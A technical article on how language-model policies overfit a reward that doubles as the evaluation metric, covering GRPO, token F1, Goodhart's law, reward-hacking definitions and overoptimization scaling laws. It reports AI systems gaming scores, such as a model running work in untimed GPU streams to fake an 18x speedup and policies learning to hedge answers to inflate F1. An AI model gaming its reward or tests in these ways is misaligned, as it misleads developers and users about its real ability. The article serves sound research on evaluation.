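# Overfitting to the reward metric when reinforcement learning trains and tests on the same formula

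## Using one formula as both reward and test score

When reinforcement learning trains a language model, the model writes several outputs, a formula gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers also need a formula, called the evaluation metric, to report how good the trained model is, and very often they use the same one. The model's score can then rise because it has learned what the formula rewards, even though it is no better at the task.

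Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, ran into this problem when they trained a model to write faster programs for graphics processors. The reward was the running time of a reference program divided by the running time of the model's version. The test score was the average of the same ratio over the 250 tasks of a benchmark called KernelBench. The benchmark's timer covered only one of the processor's queues of operations, known as streams. In 82 tasks, the model's program opened extra streams and ran work in them untimed. The average speedup was 18×, which Li and colleagues call "entirely artificial" because the computation ran no faster. After making the timer wait for every stream and closing several other loopholes, they reported an average speedup of 3.12× and a median of 1.42×.

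Most formulas have quirks that are less obvious than a broken timer, such as scoring short answers higher or giving credit for a few matching words, and a model can learn to exploit those too. Overfitting to the reward metric is a rise in the shared score that comes from such quirks rather than from better work on the task, and that persists on new test questions. The part of a score increase that reflects no improvement on the task is the metric-specific gain.

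### From reward to update

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to every possible output. Researchers call the model under training the policy, because it acts as a rule for choosing outputs. A common way to train a policy is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. It repeats four steps:

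1. Take a prompt, such as a maths question, and sample a group of *G* outputs from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. Compute a reward for each output.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage, which compares the output with the rest of its group.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that the tokens of outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and the tokens of outputs with a negative advantage less so. A clipping rule limits the size of each change, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

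The advantage of output *i* is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four outputs earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful output has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives the policy no reason to prefer one output to another. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) notes.)

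The basic version gives every token of an output the same advantage and uses only the numerical reward, so the update does not depend on why an output scored well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all outputs succeed or nearly all fail. If one of 64 outputs succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9; if half succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. This helps when the model has found a rare correct solution to a hard problem, but a rare wrong output that the formula scores as right gets the same advantage. Li and colleagues capped their normalised rewards at 1.5 so that no single high score, legitimate or not, could dominate training.

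### Exact match and token F1

The two main formulas for scoring short answers both go back to *SQuAD* (2016), a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. The scoring code first normalises the model's answer and the reference answer. In *BOS Summary* (2026), this means converting the text to lower case, removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapsing repeated spaces.

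Exact match (EM) is 1 if the two normalised strings are identical and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{EM} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if normalised answer} = \text{normalised reference}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the reference is "monsoon trough", the answer "The monsoon trough." scores 1.

Token F1 gives partial credit. It ignores word order and counts the words that the answer and the reference share. Precision *P* is that count divided by the number of words in the answer, recall *R* is the same count divided by the number of words in the reference, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

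$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the answer and reference share no words, F1 is 0. The answer "movement of the monsoon trough" has four words once the article is removed, and two of them match the same reference, so *P* = 1/2, *R* = 1 and F1 = 2/3. Its exact-match score is 0. When a question has several reference answers, both metrics use the highest score.

The monsoon pair comes from *SQuAD*, where people answering the same questions differed mostly over inessential words like these. Scored against one another's answers, they reached only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Both formulas therefore measure the form of an answer along with its content. They can also give a wrong answer the same score as an acceptable one. If the reference is "14 March 1879", the wrong answer "14 March 1880" shares two of three words and earns an F1 of 2/3, the same as the acceptable monsoon answer.

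In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a question-answering model with rewards from a second model that had no access to the reference answers. With the weakest version of that reward, exact match fell from 32.5% to 9.6%. But a separate language model, used only for grading, marked 37.0% of the answers correct before training and 37.5% after. The answers had become longer, growing from 2.6 words to 5.5 on average, and even adding the year to a film title, as in "Dr. Socrates (1935)" for "Dr. Socrates", is enough to turn a 1 into a 0. Exact match was not the reward in this experiment. But if it can fall 23 points with no loss of correctness, a wordy model trained on exact match can presumably gain points just by learning to be brief.

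### Three failures that look alike

In ordinary overfitting, a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. The remedy is to apply the same metric to held-out data, meaning test questions the model did not train on. For example, the statistical baseline in *SQuAD* (2016) had an F1 of 91.7% on the training questions and 51.0% on new ones.

Over-optimisation means training on an imperfect reward past the point where true quality stops rising. *Over Optimization*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, distinguishes it from overfitting. An over-optimised model has become better at the proxy, the measurable stand-in for what people want, but improving the proxy score no longer improves true quality. *Lecture 9*, Lambert's slides for an accompanying course, states that the proxy score improves on validation data too, and classes over-optimisation as a problem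 of measurement rather than generalisation.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a training run on medical questions in which the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria against which a language model judges each output. The proxy score and a "gold" score that stood for true quality rose together until about step 240. The gold score peaked there at 31.2% and was lower by step 600, while the proxy kept climbing to 72%. The experimenters could detect the decline because they had a second score to compare with the proxy.

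A developer who reports only the shared formula has no such second curve. Testing on new questions does not provide one, because the formula has the same quirks on every question. A policy that has learned to start extra streams can do so in a new program, and one that hedges by listing several candidate answers gains word overlap on unseen questions too. Training and test scores stay close together because the skill of scoring well carries over to new questions, and this looks like healthy generalisation.

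A policy can overfit to the reward metric without its true quality falling. It can improve slowly at the task while its score rises quickly, so the score overstates the improvement even if training has not run too long. Detecting this requires a held-out metric, a scoring rule that was not used in training or in choosing which saved version of the model to keep. A held-out metric is more useful if it also rejects some of the wrong outputs that the shared formula accepts.

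Research on machine translation has a name for the underlying situation. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call it metric interference: the use of the same or related metrics for tuning a system and for evaluating it. They write an ordinary evaluation as

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h(x), r),$$

where the metric *M* compares the output *h(x)* of a model *h* on input *x* with a reference *r*. If the metric has helped to set the model's weights *θ*, this becomes

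$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h(x;\theta(\mathcal{M})), r).$$

The metric is now used both to train the model and to test it. Its scores therefore correlate less well with human judgement, and developers who rely on them become too optimistic. Pombal and colleagues tested two other uses of metrics, filtering training data and choosing among candidate translations, so their measurements don't show how large the effect is under reinforcement learning. Their definition does cover reinforcement learning, however. It also covers "related" metrics, and a second metric with the same biases as the first is a poor check on it.

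### Why developers share the formula

There is a good argument for doing so, and Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, made it early. Developers usually trained text generators to predict the next word of a human-written text, by minimising

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Ranzato and colleagues saw two mismatches between how these systems were then trained and how people used and judged them. During training the model continued from correct words, but in use it continued from its own, so early mistakes compounded. The loss was also calculated one word at a time, while the published scores were calculated on whole texts. For translation the usual score was BLEU, which measures how many of the output's short word sequences occur in the reference and penalises outputs that are too short. For summaries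 they used ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's word pairs that the output contains.

BLEU and ROUGE-2 are not differentiable, so ordinary gradient training cannot use them directly. Reinforcement learning can, because it needs only the score. Ranzato and colleagues let the model generate a sequence, computed BLEU or ROUGE-2 as the reward, and applied REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a word choice more likely when the reward is higher than expected and less likely when it is lower. Starting from a random policy did not work, so they began with a model that had already learned to predict words. They first applied the reward to the last few words of each sequence, then extended it backwards in stages until it covered the whole sequence.

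"Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" used the test metric as the reward and compared the results with word-by-word training. The ROUGE-2 score for summaries rose from 13.01 to 16.22, and BLEU scores rose from 17.74 to 20.73 for translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 for image captions. The paper concluded that it is important to optimise for the metric used at test time.

Ranzato and colleagues also scored the summaries with BLEU. The model trained on ROUGE-2 got 5.80, below the 8.16 of the model that had only learned to predict words. Training on BLEU instead gave 9.32 on BLEU and 15.1 on ROUGE-2, an improvement on both. The researchers took the 5.80 as further evidence for training on the metric that will be reported. It could equally mean that part of the ROUGE-2 gain was specific to ROUGE-2, which rewards recall and doesn't penalize padding. The scores alone can't show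 which reading is right, because BLEU and ROUGE-2 are both only proxies for summary quality. Using the same metric for training and testing removes a mismatch between them, but the argument for doing so is only as strong as the metric. If the metric doesn't capture what people want, the test score will hide that.

Using the test score as the reward is also convenient, because a benchmark with reference answers comes with a scoring function that is automatic, takes little compute and is already familiar to readers. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) uses token F1 directly as the reward for a search agent, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A single function now often serves as the reward, the metric and the code that finds the final answer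 in a long output. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), each scorer takes a prompt, a response and a reference and returns a number between 0 and 1, which GRPO uses in training and the experimenters compute again afterwards on saved answers. Scorers can also share code by accident. On programming tasks, three of that project's scorers had different names but ran the same unit-test code, so agreement among them would have confirmed nothing. A policy can also exploit the extraction code, gaining points by putting its answer where the extractor looks.

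*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics share more than code. A reward model (a model trained to score outputs for reinforcement learning) and an evaluation metric both judge the quality of generated text. They also have the same weaknesses, including a tendency to score text on features that merely accompany good writing. Yet the two research fields rarely cite each other. In Gehrmann's sample of up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total. The method is rough because it assigns a cited paper to a field by words such as "metric", "reward" or "policy" in its title or abstract, but the venues of the cited papers support the same conclusion.

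Two small experiments suggest how much accuracy can be lost by using different metrics for the reward and the test score. On the hard part of a translation benchmark for reward models, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model. It did much worse on translations into English. In a test of judging whether summaries were faithful to their sources, a purpose-trained metric reached a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, while general models prompted as judges reached at most 0.50.

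Gehrmann recommends against merging the two fields and using one set of scorers for everything, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. On this view, the fields should share their methods for building and checking scorers, but a scorer that has been used as the reward cannot also serve as the evaluation metric.

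## Why the shared score overstates the improvement

A policy's average score under the shared formula, *M*, consists of the true quality of its work, *T*, plus an error, *B*, which covers everything the formula credits or penalises for other reasons:

$$M = T + B$$

Training can change all three:

$$\Delta M = \Delta T + \Delta B$$

The developer sees only Δ*M*, the change in the score. If the score rises by ten points, the work may be ten points better, no better, or five points worse with an error that has grown by fifteen. The growth in error, Δ*B*, is the metric-specific gain.

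Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses the same difference between score and true reward, and suggests reporting how much it has changed since the initial policy. A formula can misjudge the initial policy too, and training doesn't cause that part of the error. An error that adds the same amount to every output is harmless because it doesn't change their ranking. GRPO also removes any error that varies between prompts but is the same for every output in a group, because it subtracts the group mean. Training can exploit only errors that differ between outputs for the same prompt. These may average zero before training, but the average rises as the policy shifts probability towards outputs that the formula overrates.

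Wahi describes a production system whose developers revised the model's prompt but not its weights. After one revision adopted the vocabulary that a model judge favoured, the share of explanations passing the judge's check rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Pass rate and precision measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The decomposition gives a number for *B* only when score and quality share a scale, and in practice *T* has to come from something like independent tests or expert review.

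### A hedge that beats the best guess

Suppose a question has a one-word reference answer, and the policy assigns probability 0.6 to Vienna and 0.4 to Prague. Suppose these probabilities are accurate, so that over many such questions the more likely city is right 60% of the time. The policy can name one city or both.

If the model names both cities, its answer contains the reference whichever city is correct. Recall is then 1, precision is 1/2, token F1 is 2/3, and exact match is 0.

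| Output | Expected F1 | Expected exact match |
|---|---|---|
| "Vienna" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "Prague" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "Vienna Prague" | 0.67 | 0 |

A single guess earns its probability of being right, so with two candidates hedging pays whenever the best guess is below 2/3.

The same reasoning covers longer lists. A list of *k* one-word candidates with total probability *S* has an expected F1 of 2*S*/(*k* + 1). Adding another candidate with probability *q* raises the score if

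$$q > \frac{S}{k+1},$$

which is half the expected F1 of the list so far. Prague's 0.4 is above half of 0.6, so it goes in. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derived a similar rule for classifiers that decide which labels to assign: the best probability threshold is half the best achievable F1. They also showed that a classifier with no information at all should label every example positive. The counterpart here is a policy facing ten equally likely cities. One guess earns 0.10 on average and a list of all ten earns 0.18, so the score nearly doubles for a policy that knows nothing.

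The hedge's value depends on the reader. Someone who picks one of the two cities at random will be right half the time, which puts *T* at 0.50. Compared with answering "Vienna", the hedge raises *M* from 0.60 to 0.67 but lowers *T* from 0.60 to 0.50, so the error grows from 0 to 0.17. Exact match gives the hedge no credit.

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes F1 as a way to reward answers that are substantially correct but worded differently from the reference. A second guess benefits from the same leniency. (Under what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, a policy does best by reporting its true probabilities, but token F1 is not such a rule.)

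GRPO turns this incentive into a model update. Suppose a group of four outputs contains "Vienna", "Prague" and two copies of the hedge. If the reference is "Vienna", the rewards are 1, 0, 2/3 and 2/3, with a mean of 0.583 and a standard deviation of 0.363. The table below shows the advantages, and its last column weights the two possible references 60 to 40.

| Output | Reference is "Vienna" | Reference is "Prague" | Weighted average |
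|---|---|---|---|
| "Vienna" | +1.15 | −1.61 | +0.05 |
| "Prague" | −1.61 | +1.15 | −0.50 |
| Each hedge | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.23 |

The update makes both hedges more likely whichever city is correct. The best single guess gains a lot on some questions and loses more on others, so on average training reinforces it much less than the hedges. If the reward were exact match, the same hedges would always have an advantage of −0.58.

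How far hedging spreads depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Once three of the four outputs are hedges, a lone "Vienna" has an advantage of +1.73 when it is right and −1.73 when it is wrong. The two advantages are equal in size because of the division, even though the lone guess's reward is only 1/3 above the hedges when it is right and 2/3 below them when it is wrong. Training therefore reinforces the lone guess on average if it is right more than half the time. In this idealised case, hedging spreads but does not take over completely when the best guess has a probability of 0.6, and it can take over when that probability is below 0.5. Without the division, the threshold would be 2/3.

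### Selection without any learning

The score can overstate quality even without training. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* outputs and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that *M* and *T* are jointly normal across independent outputs, with a correlation of 0.5, and that the system picks the best of 16 by *M*. The selected output's *M* is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected *T* is above the mean by the correlation times that amount, or 0.88 standard deviations.

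The gap is wider in raw points. If the error is independent of quality, a correlation of 0.5 means that its variance is three times that of quality. Let the standard deviation of *T* be 1 point, so that the standard deviation of *M* is 2. Picking the best of 16 then raises the score by 3.53 points, of which 0.88 are quality and 2.65 are error. In general, the real share of the gain is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(B)},$$

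here one quarter.

Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that picking the highest-scoring output is still the right choice, because a higher *M* means a higher expected *T*. But it is a mistake to report the winner's score as its quality. The post's remedy is in effect a held-out metric whose error is independent of the first metric's. In the example, the held-out score would rise by 0.88 points on average, which is the true gain. The same arithmetic applies when a developer saves 16 versions of a model and publishes the best one's score, to the extent that their scores differ because of error.

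### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

These are examples of Goodhart's law. In his own version, from a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart said that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways this can happen into four types.

The best-of-16 example is the regressional variant, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact metric.

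In the extremal variant, very high scores occur in conditions where the earlier relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Garrabrant's post illustrates this by changing the normal example so that only points inside a large circle are possible. A moderate search finds outputs that are good on both measures, but an enormous search finds the point on the circle where *M* is largest and *T* is only average. As the search grows, the score keeps rising while quality rises and then falls back.

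The causal variant occurs when someone changes the metric without advancing the goal it is meant to measure. Hedging is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a form of this variant. Adding "Prague" to the answer raises F1 without changing what the policy knows.

The adversarial variant involves a second agent with its own goals. Its best-known form is named after a story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The agent changes something that was constant when the authorities chose the metric. Hedging also fits this description if the policy is treated as the agent, because the policy gave one answer per question until F1 became the reward. The categories overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant say the effects often occur together.

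*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant, objects that the regressional case doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition that includes it is very broad. The objection is fair as far as the word "collapse" goes, because in the normal example each extra point of *M* brings the same expected quarter point of *T* however hard the system selects. But the published score still exaggerates the gain fourfold, so even this mildest variant can mislead someone reading a benchmark result.

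### When a better score can mean worse work

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked a stricter question: could raising the proxy ever lower the true reward? Let *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) be the expected rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

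$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, because no choice that the proxy ranks higher is worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much. So it is sometimes safe to leave things out of a reward, but it is hard to know in advance when.

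Skalse and colleagues proved that on the set of all stochastic policies, which can mix their actions freely, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them ranks all policies equal. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action, and two linear functions that never disagree in an open region must have the same ordering everywhere. Language models can vary the probabilities of their outputs almost continuously, so the result suggests that nearly every imperfect formula is hackable in this sense. For a finite set of policies, such as a handful of saved checkpoints, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

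F1 is hackable in the two-city example because moving from "Vienna" to the hedge raises expected F1 but lowers the reader's chance of ending up with the right answer. But Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Their definition covers every pair of policies, including ones that training would never find. It also treats the proxy and true rewards symmetrically, so a dishwashing robot that happened to solve climate change but scored badly on dishes would count against its proxy.

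*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a later, less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. A formula that is not hackable under this definition can still overstate progress. In the normal example, harder selection always improves quality, but three quarters of the reported gain is still error.

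### How quality follows the score under pressure

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made *T* observable by replacing human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3-era policies against the proxies and computed both the proxy and gold scores.

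They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. For best-of-*n* it has a simple formula, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.8 for *n* = 16. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

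for best-of-*n* and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method. The first describes the early gain and the second the force that eventually reverses it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Beyond that point the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

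The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000 and found that it still held. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it can't be right very near that point.

Gao and colleagues used the Goodhart variants to interpret the curves. If the proxy's error were only independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would lag behind the proxy score but never fall. It did fall, and they attributed most of the decline, the β term, to the extremal variant. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Policy size mattered less than they had expected, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence during training had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. They did not expect adversarial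 effects from models as weak as the ones they tested, and warned that their laws might no longer hold once models became capable of them.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, although a quadratic in *d* did about as well. So the curves' rise and fall seems better supported than the particular equation.

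Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, true quality varies normally across responses with standard deviation σ, and the proxy's only information comes from *m* pairwise comparisons. A policy at divergence *K* from its starting point can then improve true quality by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pm)\}},$$

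where *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The *K* term limits any policy that stays close to its starting point, even with a perfect metric. For the best of 16 the ceiling is 1.92σ. A perfect metric would achieve 1.77σ, and the half-correlated one above achieves 0.88σ. The other term comes from the data: comparisons carry no information about responses outside them, so past a certain divergence extra optimisation cannot buy quality.

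Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons (*m*). For the smallest proxy, √(log *m*) fit the peak gold gain with an *R*² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log *m* and only 0.571 for a straight line in *m*. The results therefore support strongly diminishing returns more clearly than the exact square root. Over the tested range, a five-hundredfold increase in data raises √(log *m*) by only 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train any policies by reinforcement learning, so the law still needs testing in that setting.

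### Language models as reward and reference

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) extended this kind of experiment to generative reward models, which write a verdict instead of outputting a number as older reward models do. The task was creative writing, where no program can check the answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to decide which story in each pair was better. On held-out pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They then had it relabel story pairs and trained proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. Some proxies answered immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

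The researchers then used each proxy to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online direct preference optimisation. At every step, the policy writes two stories per prompt, the proxy picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The researchers compared saved snapshots of the policies in pairs and converted the results to Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The gold judge's ratings served as the common reference, and each proxy also had its own rating scale.

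The two ratings diverged most clearly when the reasoning judge used for training and the policy both had 4 billion parameters. The gold judge's rating of the policy peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 502 by step 460, while the training judge's rating rose from 1808 to 1972. The ratings are on separate scales, so subtracting one from the other would not give *B*, but the change in each rating can be used to estimate how often that judge would prefer the later policy. The training judge would pick the step 460 policy over the step 320 policy about 72% of the time, and the gold judge would pick it about 15% of the time.

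That was one run, and single snapshots are noisy. The gold rating of a comparison run, for example, rose by 128 points in ten steps. The pattern was milder across eight matched pairs of runs, where policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end, and those trained by immediate-answer judges lost 60. The immediate-answer judges also produced the higher peak in seven of the eight pairs, although the reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed set of human-written stories. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Accuracy on a fixed set evidently does not predict how reliable a judge will remain once a policy starts to optimise against it.

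Policy size had a different effect than in the 2022 results. Under reasoning judges, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130, which could mean that larger policies exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because Raychev and colleagues measured this in training steps and Gao and colleagues in divergence. Loosening the restraint that keeps a policy near its starting point raised the peak gold rating from 357 at the tightest setting tried to 1122 at the loosest. The policy had to move away from its starting point to improve, and a tight limit would have prevented most of the improvement.

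The gold judge also makes errors. It belongs to the same model family as the proxies, which learned from its labels, and like the more successful proxies it answers without reasoning. In one setting, 94% of the stories from an immediate-answer run's best snapshot began with the same line, and the gold judge still rated them highly. A different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of run and chose the immediate-answer story 42 times, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

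## Word-overlap scores in translation, captioning and summarisation

Some of the earliest evidence of overfitting to the reward metric comes from systems that translated sentences, captioned photographs and summarised news. Most of it dates from 2016 to 2020, when these systems were usually small networks built for one task. Several research teams also asked people to rate the outputs, so the rise in the score can be compared with a separate measure of quality.

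### What BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr count

All three scores compare an output with texts that people wrote for the same input. They count shared *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words.

For each *n* from 1 to 4, the translation score BLEU takes the share *pₙ* of the output's *n*-grams that also occur in the reference. An *n*-gram counts no more often than it occurs there, so repeating "the" gains nothing. With *c* as the length of the output and *r* as the length of the reference, the score is

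$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP}\cdot(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

Without the brevity penalty BP, a system could score well by translating only the few words it was sure of. Papineni (2002) writes that the penalty "prevents cheating". He says single-word matches measure whether the content is right and longer matches measure fluency.

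BLEU can give a high score to a scrambled sentence and a low score to a good paraphrase. Suppose the reference is "The minister said on Monday that the bridge will reopen in the spring". The scramble "reopen in the spring that the bridge will the minister said on Monday" has precisions of 13/13, 10/12, 7/11 and 4/10 for sequences of one to four words, which gives a BLEU score of 0.68. A good paraphrase, "On Monday the minister announced that the bridge would open again in spring", scores 0 because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Developers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before computing BLEU, which softens such extremes, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each sentence.

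*ROUGE* (2004) defines a family of scores based on how many *n*-grams, word sequences and word pairs a summary shares with human-written ones. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The summarisation results below use the F1 versions of these scores, so ROUGE-1 is in effect token F1 applied to a whole summary.

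*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) includes a summary of a motor-racing story that scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1. The summary opens with two good sentences and then becomes incoherent: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." A more fluent summary of the same story, from another version of the model, scored 44.00.

The F1 rule from the hedging example may explain why fragments can raise the score. Adding a word helps if its chance of matching is more than half the current score. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, that means a chance of about one in five, and a common word such as "in" might well match that often.

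Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, proposed a score for image captions that measures agreement with many human captions of the same picture. It turns each caption into a vector with one entry per *n*-gram. The entry is the *n*-gram's frequency in the caption, multiplied by the logarithm of the total number of images over the number whose human captions contain it. "Surfboard" therefore counts for much more than "a man". For a caption *c* and *m* human captions *s*ⱼ, the formula, as *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets it out, is

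$$\mathrm{CIDEr}(c,S)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{4}\,\frac{\mathbf g^n(c)\cdot \mathbf g^n(s_j)}{\lVert \mathbf g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf g^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which does not depend on their length, so writing a caption out twice barely lowers its score. For example, if the only reference is "brown dog chases ball across grass" and every *n*-gram has the same weight, the same caption scores 1 written once and 0.95 written twice in a row. CIDEr-D, the variant on the evaluation server of the COCO captioning benchmark, prevents this by capping repeated counts and penalising differences in length. It also rescales the result, so published scores can exceed 100.

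### Captions and translations

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, trained a captioning model separately on each of four metrics and tested each version on all four. For every training image, the model sampled one caption and generated another by taking the most probable word at each step, as it would in normal use. The update depended on the difference between the two captions' rewards, so the sampled caption became more likely only if it scored higher than the model's normal output. GRPO works similarly but compares each output's reward with a group average.

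The fourth metric, METEOR, also measures overlap but accepts word stems and synonyms as matches. On 5,000 test images the scores were:

| Test metric | No reward (word prediction only) | CIDEr reward | BLEU reward | ROUGE-L reward | METEOR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 90.9 | 106.3 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 80.5 |
| BLEU-4 | 28.6 | 31.9 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 52.3 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 51.3 |
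| METEOR | 24.1 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 25.9 |

The highest score on each metric comes from the model trained on that metric, which Rennie and colleagues call "an expected result". Training on METEOR raised that score by 1.8 points but lowered CIDEr by 10.4, BLEU by 3.3 and ROUGE-L by 1.0. A test that used only METEOR would have ranked this model first despite its losses on the other three metrics.

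The other rewards transferred better. Training on BLEU raised the BLEU score by 4.6 points, and training on CIDEr raised it by 3.3. The extra 1.3 points may be specific to BLEU, but we can't tell from the table, because all four metrics count overlap with the same human captions. Rennie and colleagues did not collect human ratings. They chose CIDEr as their main reward because it raised every other score, and their best system raised the top CIDEr result on the COCO server from 104.9 to 114.7.

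Their sample captions are mixed. For a photograph of a boat in an unlikely place, CIDEr training changed the strongest model's caption from "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it" to "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building", which is correct. A weaker model's caption for the same photograph changed from "a couple of bikes parked next to each other" to "a statue of a man on a bike with a building". Both of its captions are wrong, but training made the model more confident, raising the average probability it gave each word from about 37% to 69%.

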